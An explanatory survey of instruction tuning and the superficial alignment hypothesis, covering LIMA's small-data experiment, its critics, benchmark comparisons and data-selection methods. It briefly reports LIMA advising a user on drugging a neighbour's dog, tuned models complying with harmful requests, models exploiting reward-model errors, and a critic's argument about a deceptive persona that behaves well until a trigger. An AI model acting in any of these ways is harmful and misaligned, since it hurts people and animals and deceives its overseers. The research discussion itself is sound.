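# The superficial alignment hypothesis and small-data instruction tuning

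## What are instruction tuning and the superficial alignment hypothesis?

Instruction tuning turns a language model that continues text into an assistant that answers requests. Developers collect example instructions, pair each with a good response, and train the model a little further on the pairs. The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model gets nearly all of its knowledge and ability from pretraining, the earlier and far larger training stage, and that tuning mostly settles the style and format of its replies. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the hypothesis its name in *LIMA*, after using only 1,000 examples to turn a pretrained model into an assistant.

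### What a base model does with a question

A language model takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts the next token well across a huge collection of text. The resulting model, before any tuning to act as an assistant, is called a base model.

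A base model given a question continues the sort of document in which that question might appear. *Post-training*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing (2025), reproduces two failures from early work with OpenAI's GPT models. Given "Explain the moon landing to a six year old in a few sentences", the model wrote "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." Asked to translate "The small dog" into French, it wrote "The small dog crossed the road."

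Both are reasonable continuations. A line asking for the moon landing in simple words could well come from a list of exercises, where the next line would be another exercise. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, explained this kind of failure the same way in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying that the model guesses at a pattern as if the request were "text on a random webpage". InstructGPT, OpenAI's tuned version of the same model, began its answer with "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw".

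*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) reports that base models given a query tend to repeat the question, add background around it, make up further questions, or answer badly. Making the model larger does not fix this. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training (all the training that comes after pretraining), gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a very large base model from Meta. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplied George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling, plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

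The base model's first words were correct, so it had learned the fact. It had not learned to give the fact and then stop. The superficial alignment hypothesis is roughly that, in most cases, the base model already has the knowledge and only needs to learn how to respond.

### How instruction tuning works

Instruction tuning is a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means further training on example inputs together with the outputs wanted for them. For k pairs of instructions and responses, training looks for weights θ that minimise the loss

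L(θ) = (1/k) · Σᵢ −log p_θ(responseᵢ | instructionᵢ)

This loss is the average, over the examples, of the negative log probability the model assigns to the desired response given the instruction. A model produces text one token at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, its probability is 0.1 and its loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. Each training step slightly adjusts the weights to make the desired tokens more probable, which lowers the loss.

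Pretraining and SFT use the same kind of loss, but they differ in their data and in which tokens count toward the loss. In SFT, the formula conditions on the instruction, so developers usually leave the instruction's tokens out of the loss. The model learns "how to respond, not how to ask", as Lambert puts it in *Lecture 2*. SFT also updates the model in smaller steps. OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT, thirty times lower.

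The model also needs to tell the instruction from the response, so a chat template wraps each message in markers. In an example from *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024), one marker opens the user's turn, followed by "Give me a recipe for tiramisu". Another opens the assistant's turn, followed by a response starting "Tiramisu is made by" and a token that ends the sequence. Given the same request, a base model might instead continue by asking for a cake recipe. Hewitt and colleagues describe one intuition, that tuning on such pairs teaches the model to treat the first part as a request to carry out rather than a pattern to extend, and teaches it that a good response looks like the second part.

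The end token counts in the loss like the rest of the response, so the model also learns when to stop. When someone uses the model, the software writes out the conversation up to the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model generates text until it produces the end token. Base models already have a token for the end of a text, but Zhou and colleagues added a separate end-of-turn token to avoid any meaning the existing one had acquired in pretraining.

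In an exercise from the *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of Lambert's RLHF Book, readers tune a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 and print its replies every 50 steps to see how they change. At the start the model rambles, repeats the prompt and garbles the role markers. After a few hundred steps it gives concise answers and ends them properly.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

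SFT was the first of three steps in the best-known recipe of 2022, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT from its base model GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The team hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with these demonstrations. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt in a set of 33,000. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, a network that gives a response a single score. Its loss for a pair of responses is −log σ(r_preferred − r_other), where r is the score and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, so the loss falls as the preferred response's score rises relative to the other's. In the third step, the fine-tuned model wrote responses to 31,000 further prompts, the reward model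 scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the fine-tuned model's weights to raise the scores. A penalty kept the model close to its SFT version, because the reward model only approximates human judgment and a model can learn to exploit its errors.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of one given response, token by token. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) grades whole responses that the model has written, and can make bad ones less likely as well as good ones more likely.

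Contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. Fine-tuning the largest model on demonstrations took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation (one such day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for 24 hours), and training the full RLHF model took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), argued that the training "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, because using less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining leaves limited room for teaching new ones. The superficial alignment hypothesis, proposed sixteen months later, makes a similar claim.

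That argument is suggestive at best. A small budget limits how much a model can learn in tuning, but it doesn't show whether the model learned style or skill. Budgets have also grown. Developers now add reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. For DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that made this method famous in 2025, Lambert counts 147,000 GPU hours of reinforcement learning, about 5% of the 2.8 million used for pretraining. Lambert expects post-training to keep using more compute.

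### From millions of examples to a thousand

Before 2023, most public work on instruction tuning relied on large amounts of data. Researchers took existing datasets for tasks such as translation or sentiment classification and used templates to rewrite each item as an instruction with an answer. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) reported that their models' scores on unfamiliar tasks rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of training tasks, and that all but the smallest model did best with the full set of 1,836.

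| Dataset | Date | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Flan 2021 | September 2021 | 4.4 million |
| InstructGPT demonstrations | January 2022 | 13,000 |
| Super-Natural Instructions | April 2022 | 5 million |
| Flan 2022 | October 2022 | 15 million |
| xP3 | November 2022 | 81 million |
| Self-Instruct | December 2022 | 82,000 |
| Alpaca | March 2023 | 52,000 |
| LIMA | May 2023 | 1,000 |

The larger counts are rough. Longpre and colleagues warn that the figures depend on how one counts, and Jurafsky and Martin give 12 million for Super-Natural Instructions.

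Early evidence suggested that collecting more examples was the wrong goal. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from Flan 2021, and separately on a similar collection called T0. On requests from OpenAI's customers, both models did worse than the one tuned on 13,000 demonstrations. They thought this was partly because academic datasets favour tasks that are easy to score, like classification, while about 57% of the customers' requests called for open-ended writing.

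Stanford's *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) started with 175 human-written examples and used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI assistant model, to generate 52,000 similar ones for under $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA 7B, a small base model from Meta, on this data took three hours and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison with text-davinci-003, Alpaca won 90 times and lost 89. The team was "quite surprised" by this result, given the small model and the "modest amount" of data. The evidence was thin, since the judges were the five student authors. Alpaca also seemed more prone than text-davinci-003 to making things up, and named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania (it is Dodoma).

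In March 2023, researchers considered 52,000 examples a small number. Two months later, Zhou and colleagues used 1,000, and human raters still tended to prefer their model to one of the same size tuned on Alpaca's data.

Large datasets have since become common again. The RLHF Book recommends around a million prompts for a model that will be trained further. LIMA's examples came to roughly 750,000 tokens, while the SFT data for Olmo 3, a reasoning model from late 2025, came to about 20 billion by Lambert's count. Defenders of the superficial alignment hypothesis now have to explain what the additional data contributes.

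### The hypothesis and its three claims

Zhou and colleagues write, "A model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining". In their view, alignment teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Pretraining text contains exercise lists, forum threads, news, code and much else, and a base model can continue any of it. In some of that text, a knowledgeable person answers a question politely and then stops. Tuning, on this view, makes the model produce that kind of text consistently. If so, they add, one could tune a base model well enough "with a rather small set of examples".

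Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, who are critics, break this into three claims:

1. A model's knowledge comes from pretraining.
2. Post-training is largely about style and teaches no new capability.
3. A small number of examples saturates performance on a task, so that further examples bring no gain.

Their versions are stricter than the original. They write that a model learns its knowledge "entirely" in pretraining, where Zhou and colleagues write "almost entirely". A single fact learned in tuning would refute their version of the first claim but not the original. Their second claim is also stricter because it requires saturation, and a dataset can be good enough without saturating anything.

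One of these claims can also hold while another fails. For example, a base model might have learned all the algebra it needs but still often make mistakes when it has to chain five steps together. Training on ten thousand worked solutions might make it reliable without teaching it any new facts. The claim about knowledge would then hold, but the claim about small numbers of examples would fail. The claim about capability would depend on whether becoming reliable at something the model could already do occasionally counts as gaining a new capability, which is what much of the dispute is about.

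Zhou and colleagues deduce from the hypothesis that a small dataset should suffice, then count its success as strong support for the hypothesis. But a small dataset could suffice for other reasons. Chat may be an easy test, or the base model's pretraining data may already have included plenty of assistant-like text.

The hypothesis is still disputed. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) defends a strong version, arguing that fine-tuning on 1,000 reasoning examples formats an ability the model already has, and that no amount of post-training can bring out a capability that pretraining never supplied. Lambert calls the hypothesis wrong because base models trained by reinforcement learning on some mathematics problems learn to write out long chains of reasoning, and then score higher on a range of reasoning tests. The two sides could agree on every score and still disagree about what to call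 the improvement. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) attributes the dispute to undefined terms, including "knowledge" and "capabilities", and proposes measuring superficiality by the length of a program.

"Alignment" here means getting a model to behave as an assistant that answers requests in a suitable tone and declines some harmful ones. In AI safety, the word has a broader meaning, which includes whether a system's aims match what people intend and whether they would still match if the system were much more capable or nobody were watching it. Evidence that a thousand examples can produce a good assistant therefore doesn't show that they can make a system safe. Vergara-Browne and colleagues write "adapted" instead of "aligned" to avoid confusing the two meanings.

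### How researchers measure the result

Five benchmarks come up repeatedly in this debate. The first two use a language model, called an LLM judge, to grade a response or pick the better of two. The other three check responses against a fixed answer or rule.

- AlpacaEval gives two models the same set of everyday instructions and reports the win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers one model's response; a later version corrects for the judge's taste for long responses.
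- MT-Bench consists of 80 two-turn conversations, which the judge scores from 1 to 10.
- GSM8K is a set of grade-school mathematics word problems, each with a single numerical answer.
- IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas.
- MMLU asks multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from the sciences to the humanities, as a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

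## What did the LIMA experiment show?

Zhou and colleagues tested their tuned model, LIMA ("less is more for alignment"), by asking people whether they preferred its answers to those of five other assistants. The study used none of the five benchmarks mentioned above.

### The 1,000 examples

Three quarters of LIMA's training examples came from websites where people answer each other's questions or share their writing. The team wrote or edited the rest.

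| Source | Examples | Average prompt (tokens) | Average response (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 117 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 119 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 12 | 1,811 |
| Reddit's r/WritingPrompts | 150 | 34 | 274 |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 50 | 236 | 92 |
| Written by the team | 200 | 40 | 334 |

Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites whose users vote on the answers. The team took high-scoring questions from across the network and kept the top answer to each if its score was at least 10. Automatic filters then removed answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, were written in the first person, or mentioned other answers. For wikiHow, a site of how-to guides, the team used each article's title as the prompt and its text as the response. The most popular comments on Reddit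 are often jokes, so the team picked stories and poems from Reddit by hand.

The LIMA researchers wrote 200 prompts and answered them in one consistent tone, often acknowledging the question before answering it. Preliminary experiments suggested that this consistency improved the model, and the researchers guessed that the acknowledgement helps it reason step by step. The training set also has 13 prompts that ask for something toxic or malicious, with responses that refuse some or all of the request and explain why. Another 50 examples come from Super-Natural Instructions. Each is from a different task, such as summarising, and the researchers lightly edited some of them.

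The team aimed to combine varied prompts with uniform responses. Based on the averages in the table, wikiHow supplies almost half of the tokens and the team's own examples about a tenth. LIMA therefore learned mostly from long, well-organised articles and forum answers selected by simple rules.

### Training and scale

The base model was LLaMA 65B, which Meta had released three months earlier. Training ran for 15 epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 32 examples, for a total of about 470 weight updates.

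As LIMA trained, its perplexity on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples got worse, while ChatGPT's grades for its answers went up. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and developers often use it to decide when to stop training, because worsening perplexity on held-out text usually means that a model is overfitting. Here it was a poor guide to when to stop, so the team used 50 development prompts to choose a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) by hand, from between the fifth and tenth epochs. That choice added some human guidance beyond the 1,000 training examples.

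At about 750,000 tokens, the dataset is roughly as long as six novels. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, give 1.4 trillion tokens for pretraining, so the ratio of data is

1.4 × 10¹² / (7.5 × 10⁵) ≈ 1.9 million.

The ratio of compute is smaller, because tuning went through its data 15 times while pretraining used most of its text only once. Training cost is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens processed. The number of weights is the same in both stages, which leaves

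1.4 × 10¹² / (15 × 7.5 × 10⁵) ≈ 124,000.

Pretraining took 1,022,362 GPU-hours. At the same speed of 380 tokens per second per GPU, LIMA's 15 epochs of tuning would take about eight GPU-hours. The real figure was probably higher because small tuning runs are usually less efficient, but even ten times that estimate would be less than 0.01% of the pretraining time.

Six novels' worth of text can't hold much general knowledge, which supports the claim that LIMA's knowledge came from pretraining. LLaMA had probably seen some of the fine-tuning text already. Stack Exchange made up 2% of its pretraining data, or about 28 billion tokens, with answers sorted from highest score to lowest. The base model had therefore seen a great many questions followed by good answers before anyone tuned it.

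### What the raters preferred

The test had 300 prompts, 70 from Reddit and 230 that a second group of the paper's authors wrote. Crowd workers saw one response from LIMA and one from another assistant, and said which was significantly better or that neither was. The five other assistants were four commercial models, as of April 2023, and Alpaca 65B, which was LLaMA 65B tuned on the Alpaca data.

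Zhou and colleagues highlight how often LIMA's response was equal or preferred, shown in the last column below. *MetaAI*, a critical forum post from the same year subtitled "less is less for alignment", lists wins and losses separately. The remaining comparisons are ties.

| Opponent | LIMA better | Neither | Opponent better | LIMA equal or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 74% |
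| DaVinci003 (OpenAI) | 44% | 21% | 35% | 65% |
| Bard (Google) | 33% | 25% | 42% | 58% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 24% | 22% | 54% | 46% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 18% | 25% | 57% | 43% |

The last column counts ties in LIMA's favour. If ties are counted in GPT-4's favour instead, GPT-4 was equal or preferred to LIMA in 82% of cases. The forum post estimates how often LIMA would have won if raters had been forced to choose. It assumes that the strength of preference is normally distributed and that raters declare a tie when their preference in either direction falls below a threshold, then works out the average preference from the wins and losses. On that estimate, LIMA would beat Alpaca 64% of the time, DaVinci003 54%, Bard 45%, Claude 34% and GPT-4 29%.

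With only 300 prompts, LIMA's nine-point lead over DaVinci003 has a 95% margin of error of about ten points, so the test doesn't establish which was better. The same goes for Bard's lead over LIMA. The gaps with Alpaca, Claude and GPT-4 are far outside the margin.

A bigger problem is that four of the five opponents had a different base model from LIMA. GPT-4 may have won because of better pretraining, better tuning or both, and the comparison can't show which. Only Alpaca 65B had the same base model, and that result shows that 1,000 good examples can beat 52,000 machine-written ones. To find out whether further tuning adds anything, the team would have needed to compare LIMA with a version of LLaMA 65B tuned on a large set of good examples, or with RLHF.

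GPT-4 also judged the pairs. Its choices followed the same trends, and it chose LIMA's response over its own 19% of the time. On a shared sample, GPT-4 agreed with crowd workers 78% of the time, nearly as often as crowd workers agreed with each other (82%).

The team graded 50 of LIMA's responses themselves. They rated 25 excellent and 19 acceptable, and judged that 6 failed to meet the prompt's requirements. However, 43 of the 50 prompts had a training example in a related format. The two groups of authors had been in "significant contact" beforehand, and the team acknowledges that their shared assumptions show in the data. As a check, the team looked at 20 responses to prompts unlike the training examples and rated 9 excellent, 7 acceptable and 4 failures. That is close to the main result, though with only 20 prompts the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%.

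On 30 sensitive prompts, LIMA responded safely to 24, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It refused to give a celebrity's address. It did worse when malicious intent was implicit. For example, when a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's dog to keep it quiet at night, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and gave guidelines for using it.

### Changing the data

The team switched to LLaMA 7B for its ablations, which are experiments that vary one ingredient at a time. It used at least 2,000 examples because the smaller model was less stable with 1,000. ChatGPT graded five responses to each test prompt for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 6.

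- **Quality.** Filtered Stack Exchange answers gave a model that scored half a point higher than unfiltered ones did.
- **Diversity.** Filtered Stack Exchange data also beat wikiHow data, in which every prompt is a how-to question. The team concedes that the two sites may differ in other ways.
- **Quantity.** Up to 16 times as much filtered Stack Exchange data brought no improvement.

ChatGPT was told to give a detailed and insightful response a 5, and a 6 only if it was also clearly structured, with headings, bullet points or numbered lists. The quality filters select partly for length and tone. A plateau in these grades is therefore weak evidence that accuracy or problem-solving would also level off. The extra data in the quantity test also came from a single source, so the test can't show what harder or more varied examples would have done.

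Two smaller experiments are better evidence for the hypothesis. LIMA was trained only on single exchanges. In ten live conversations, it referred back to earlier turns but failed on 15 of 42 turns. The team then wrote 10 dialogues, adapted 20 more from Stack Exchange comment threads, and retrained from the base model on all 1,030 examples. The new version failed on 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty dialogues seem far too few to teach conversation from scratch, so the base model presumably had most of the ability already. The evidence is still only ten conversations, which the team both conducted and graded.

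The other experiment tested the structure of answers. In early tests LIMA often failed to follow instructions about layout, so the team added six training examples with formatting requirements, such as a product page with three named sections. They then asked for a coffee shop's marketing plan under five given headings. The model trained without the six examples opened with an executive summary and didn't use the headings. The model trained with them used all five in order, although no training example was a marketing plan. The paper prints two such comparisons but gives no success rate.

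### The "less is less" critique

*MetaAI* mainly criticizes the LIMA team for running no standard benchmarks. The post argues that users care whether a chatbot can write working code or pass a medical exam, and that a rater's preference is a poor proxy for that.

One commenter replied that MMLU measures capability, which alignment training is very unlikely to improve. If that is right, the hypothesis predicts that fine-tuning would leave the score unchanged, which the team could have checked. Touvron and colleagues had already run such a test on the same base model, LLaMA 65B, and found that a brief round of instruction tuning raised its MMLU score from 63.4% to 68.9%. That single run doesn't show whether the model gained knowledge or got better at answering exam questions, but LIMA's score would still have been a useful comparison.

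Another commenter called the critique overstated, arguing that human evaluation is generally better than most benchmarks because test questions leak into training data and many benchmarks are badly designed. The commenter added that GPT-4 was the best model available, so it was impressive that LIMA held up against it at all. Both points are fair, but people can easily miss errors in a fluent answer. In one conversation in the LIMA paper, the model wrongly describes Buzz Aldrin stepping onto the Moon before Neil Armstrong.

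The post also argues that developers use RLHF to make harmful or false output rarer, rather than to win preference tests. This is only partly right, since InstructGPT's reward model learned from contractors' preferences. The point about rare failures is more convincing, because a chatbot that gives slightly better answers most of the time but abuses the user one time in ten could still win a comparison like LIMA's.

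On safety, the post objects that the authors wrote most of the test prompts themselves and didn't try the 30 sensitive ones on any other model, so there is nothing to compare LIMA's 80% with. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) later made this kind of comparison with other base models in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. They gave each model 100 harmful requests and counted the responses that got the worst possible rating for harm.

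| Base model | Before tuning | After LIMA tuning | Developer's own assistant version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66% | 84% | 0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 80% | 82% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 92% | 68% | 6% |
| Qwen 3B | 29% | 17% | 0% |

These requests were probably more blatant than many of the 30 in the original test. Even so, 13 refusals among 1,000 training examples evidently don't make a model reliably safe.

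The last argument in the post *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false* is theoretical. A base model imitates many kinds of writer, some of them harmful or deceptive. A small set of good answers is consistent with an honest writer, but also with a deceptive one who behaves well until some trigger, so fine-tuning can't rule out the deceptive one. A commenter objected that the hypothesis doesn't claim to rule out bad responses. The critic replied in the thread that the real target was the corollary, that a small set of examples can tune a model "sufficiently", and conceded that the paper doesn't define the word. If 80% safe responses are sufficient, the corollary might hold. The theoretical argument also isn't specific to small datasets. A million good answers are consistent with the same deceptive writer, so if the argument works at all, it applies to supervised fine-tuning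 on any amount of data.

### Tests on other base models

Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023) supplied the missing benchmarks in *LIMIT*. They tuned MosaicML's base models MPT-7B and MPT-30B on LIMA's data and on general instruction datasets of more than 56,000 examples. With GPT-4 as judge, the 30B model tuned on LIMA's data won 60.7% of comparisons against the one tuned on the full general dataset. On a suite of 34 benchmarks, tuning on LIMA's data raised the base model's scores, but tuning on the general data raised them more, especially on reading comprehension.

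The size of the general dataset didn't matter much. On the benchmarks, 1,000 random examples from it matched the full set for the 30B model, and 5,000 did for the 7B model. Models tuned on these samples combined with LIMA's examples did well on both the benchmarks and the open-ended questions, which GPT-4 judged. A small dataset was enough for either test if its examples suited that test, and LIMA's suited the open-ended one. Jha and colleagues note that GPT-4 may simply rate longer, bulleted responses higher. They also tuned each model only once per dataset, so they couldn't measure how much the scores vary between runs.

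A much larger comparison on newer models supports LIMA's claim about quantity but not its claim about careful selection. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) tuned ten base models with roughly 7 to 9 billion weights, including Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and OLMo. They tuned each on 1,000 examples from each of several datasets and tested the results on 12 benchmarks. LIMA's data brought no substantial gains over Alpaca or UltraChat, another general chat dataset. On three of the models, they also tried 20,000 examples and found no consistent advantage over 1,000. However, most of the benchmarks have fixed answers, so a better conversational style would barely affect the scores.

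Later work has found that more data can help, at least when the examples are difficult. *PiKa* (2025) reports that training Llama 3 8B on 30,000 hard examples, thirty times LIMA's number, produced a better assistant than Meta's own version, which used more than 10 million. The comparison used AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, which both rely on an LLM judge, so it covers the same kind of open-ended answering that LIMA's raters assessed.

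LIMA's results are worse on mathematics. Chen and colleagues tested the same four base models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. LIMA tuning raised Llama 2 13B from 6.6% to 11.4%, while Meta's chat version of that model reached 32.4%. Qwen 3B fell from 63.8% to 49.1%, and Mistral 7B fell from 22.4% to 1.4%. A thousand mostly non-mathematical examples are unlikely to have erased Mistral's ability to do arithmetic. Part of the fall may come from a training run that went wrong, or from the scoring, which takes the last number in a response as its answer and would miss a correct answer followed by another number.

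A base model can score this low and still have the ability. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that none of the base models they tested scored above 30% on GSM8K unaided, but a program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, was enough to bring Olmo 3 32B, a recent base model, to 72.2%.

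## Does selecting examples beat choosing at random?

Zhou and colleagues thought LIMA worked partly because they had chosen its examples with care. Choosing by hand is slow, so researchers soon looked for ways to automate it. Most of their methods score every example in a large pool and keep the best. Drawing a random sample of the same size takes almost no effort, so a method is only worth using if the examples it selects train a better model than random ones do.

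### Letting ChatGPT grade the data

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, started with the Alpaca dataset, in which they found many wrong or irrelevant responses. Each of its 52,002 items is a triple, made up of an instruction, an optional input such as a passage to summarise, and a response. Their method has three steps:

1. Show ChatGPT each triple and ask it to rate the accuracy of the response from 0 to 5.
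2. Keep the triples that score at least 4.5. This leaves 9,229, or about 18%.
3. Fine-tune LLaMA on these with Alpaca's own training script and settings.

For the 7B model (7 billion weights), this cut training from 80 minutes to 14. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model, AlpaGasus, to Alpaca on four sets of test prompts. Three people also compared the 13B versions on 160 prompts, and by majority vote AlpaGasus won 63 times, tied 64 and lost 33. Its lead of 19 percentage points has a margin of error of about 12, so it is unlikely to be due to luck.

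Beating the full dataset doesn't show that ChatGPT's scores were useful, because any smaller set might have done the same. The team therefore trained another model on an equally large random sample. GPT-4 preferred AlpaGasus to this model too. The benchmark scores for the 7B models were much closer:

| Benchmark | Random sample | Selected by ChatGPT | All 52,002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (hard reasoning problems) | 31.89 | 33.76 | 33.01 |
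| DROP (reading comprehension) | 25.88 | 26.03 | 25.87 |
| HumanEval (Python programming) | 11.59 | 12.20 | 11.69 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 36.93 | 38.78 | 40.86 |

AlpaGasus beat the random sample on all four benchmarks, though the gap on HumanEval was only one problem out of 164. On MMLU it scored about two points lower than the model trained on the full dataset, and the 13B version showed a similar drop (46.12 against 47.89). The rejected examples may have helped somewhat with exam questions, even if they made the model a worse assistant.

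The number of good examples also mattered. Models trained on 3,000 or 6,000 of the selected triples did worse than the one trained on all 9,229, and it took about 6,000 to match Alpaca. LIMA's ablations, by contrast, found no benefit from adding more data of the same quality.

### Keeping the longest responses

Selecting examples by response length, a much simpler rule, also worked well. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tuned Llama 2 7B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses. With GPT-4 as judge, this model won 46.3% of comparisons against the same base model tuned on LIMA's data, and lost 28.3%. It also beat models tuned on all of Alpaca and on the 1,000 examples that ChatGPT scored highest. Human evaluators, whom the team told to ignore length, preferred it to the full-Alpaca model in 71.0% of 425 judgments.

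ChatGPT had given most of these long examples a score of 3.5, so AlpaGasus's threshold would have excluded them. The two rules choose almost entirely different examples, yet training on either selection gives better results than training on the full dataset. It is therefore doubtful that either rule measures what makes an example good for training.

LLM judges tend to favour long answers, so the model might have won just by writing more. Zhao and colleagues ran several checks:

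- LIMA's training responses are more than twice as long as the selected Alpaca ones, and the two tuned models write answers of similar length. Length therefore can't explain the win over LIMA.
- The team stopped the full-Alpaca and AlpaGasus models from ending an answer before the 150th token. Judges still preferred the model trained on long responses.
- With Mistral 7B, they asked the full-Alpaca model for a set number of paragraphs, which brought its answers to 197 tokens on average against 184. The result was the same.
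- Doubling the maximum answer length made the answers of their best model 38% longer, while its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 fell by 0.05 points.
- Over most of the training run, answers got shorter while the win rate rose.

The second check is weak, since a model that is forced to keep writing after it has finished answering will probably add padding. The other checks are more convincing, and together they make it unlikely that length alone explains the gain.

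The gain looks smaller on other tests. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the 7B model trained on the 1,000 long responses had a win rate of 3.16% against GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 2.74% for both LIMA's data and the full Alpaca set. That gap is about three of the benchmark's 805 prompts. With Llama 2 13B as the base model, LIMA's data did better than the long responses. Having GPT-3.5 criticise and rewrite the long responses raised the 7B model's win rate from 3.16% to 6.00%, a far larger gain than choosing them had produced. The main comparisons also left out a random sample of 1,000, which was needed to show whether selecting by length helped.

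### Tests against several random samples

Diddee and Ippolito (2024) made that comparison in *Chasing Random*. They tuned LLaMA 7B on 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples from each of four datasets, and drew three random samples for each setting. They tested ChatGPT scoring, the longest-response rule and two other methods, Cherry and DEITA. The Cherry method selects examples whose instruction does little to help the model predict the response. DEITA combines a quality score with a rule against choosing similar examples.

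On AlpacaEval, with a correction for response length, only DEITA consistently beat the random samples. Rankings also changed with the number of examples. On Dolly, a dataset written by Databricks employees, Cherry was the best method for choosing 5,000 examples and the worst for choosing 10,000.

The results also varied by benchmark. Models trained on random samples did worst on MMLU but did well on the average of seven similar tests. Methods that did well on AlpacaEval often did no better than others on IFEval, although both are meant to measure instruction following. If a paper reports only one benchmark, that choice can determine whether a method looks good or useless.

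Selection can also cost more than it saves. Training on all of Alpaca cost $15.60 on rented hardware. Scoring the dataset cost $12.66 with ChatGPT, $33.80 with DEITA and $111.15 with Cherry, not counting the training on the chosen examples. A developer who reuses the scores for many training runs might recover the cost.

One of Diddee and Ippolito's results does favour selection. They also drew random samples after removing every example that any of the methods had picked, and models trained on these samples did worse than the other models in most tests. The methods seem to find useful examples, but an ordinary random sample contains enough of them to do about as well.

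In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared six selection methods with five random samples, using larger pools. They chose 10,000 examples from OpenHermes 2.5, which has over a million, and from about 440,000 English conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chats with ChatGPT. They tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B and averaged the scores on five benchmarks. None of the methods was significantly better than random, though with so few benchmarks the test could have missed a modest advantage.

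Llama 3's average score ranged from 51.6 to 54.0 depending on which 10,000 random examples from OpenHermes it was trained on. A study that compares its selection method with only one random sample could easily mistake a two-point difference caused by sampling for an effect of the method.

Xia and colleagues think random samples do well because they keep the variety of the pool. Picking the examples that were hardest for Llama 3 to predict gave an average benchmark score of only 47.6. Grouping similar examples into clusters and then picking the hardest from each raised the average to 52.5. Choosing by length within each cluster raised it to 56.2, compared with 57.2 for training on all of OpenHermes. These benchmarks don't use an LLM judge, so a judge's bias toward long answers can't explain this result. With Qwen2, however, choosing by length had no clear advantage over random sampling.

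If almost any varied sample works about equally well, that fits the superficial alignment hypothesis but gives less support to LIMA's emphasis on careful curation.

### Selecting for a known task

The methods so far mostly try to find examples that are good in general. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, got better results by looking for examples that resemble a particular task. Their preferred method, RDS+, is a version of representation-based data similarity (RDS). It works as follows:

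1. Collect some query examples, from tens to hundreds, of the task the model should do well on.
2. Run each query example and each candidate in the pool through the base model. Average the activations in its last layer over all the tokens, with more weight on later ones, to get one vector per example.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between each query vector q and candidate vector d, which is q·d / (|q||d|). It equals 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
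4. Go through the query examples in turn, each time adding the most similar candidate not yet chosen, until the set is large enough.

Selecting candidates for each query example in turn ensures that every query example has some influence on the final set. To cover several tasks with one dataset, the method scores each candidate by its best match within each task, then selects candidates for each task in turn.

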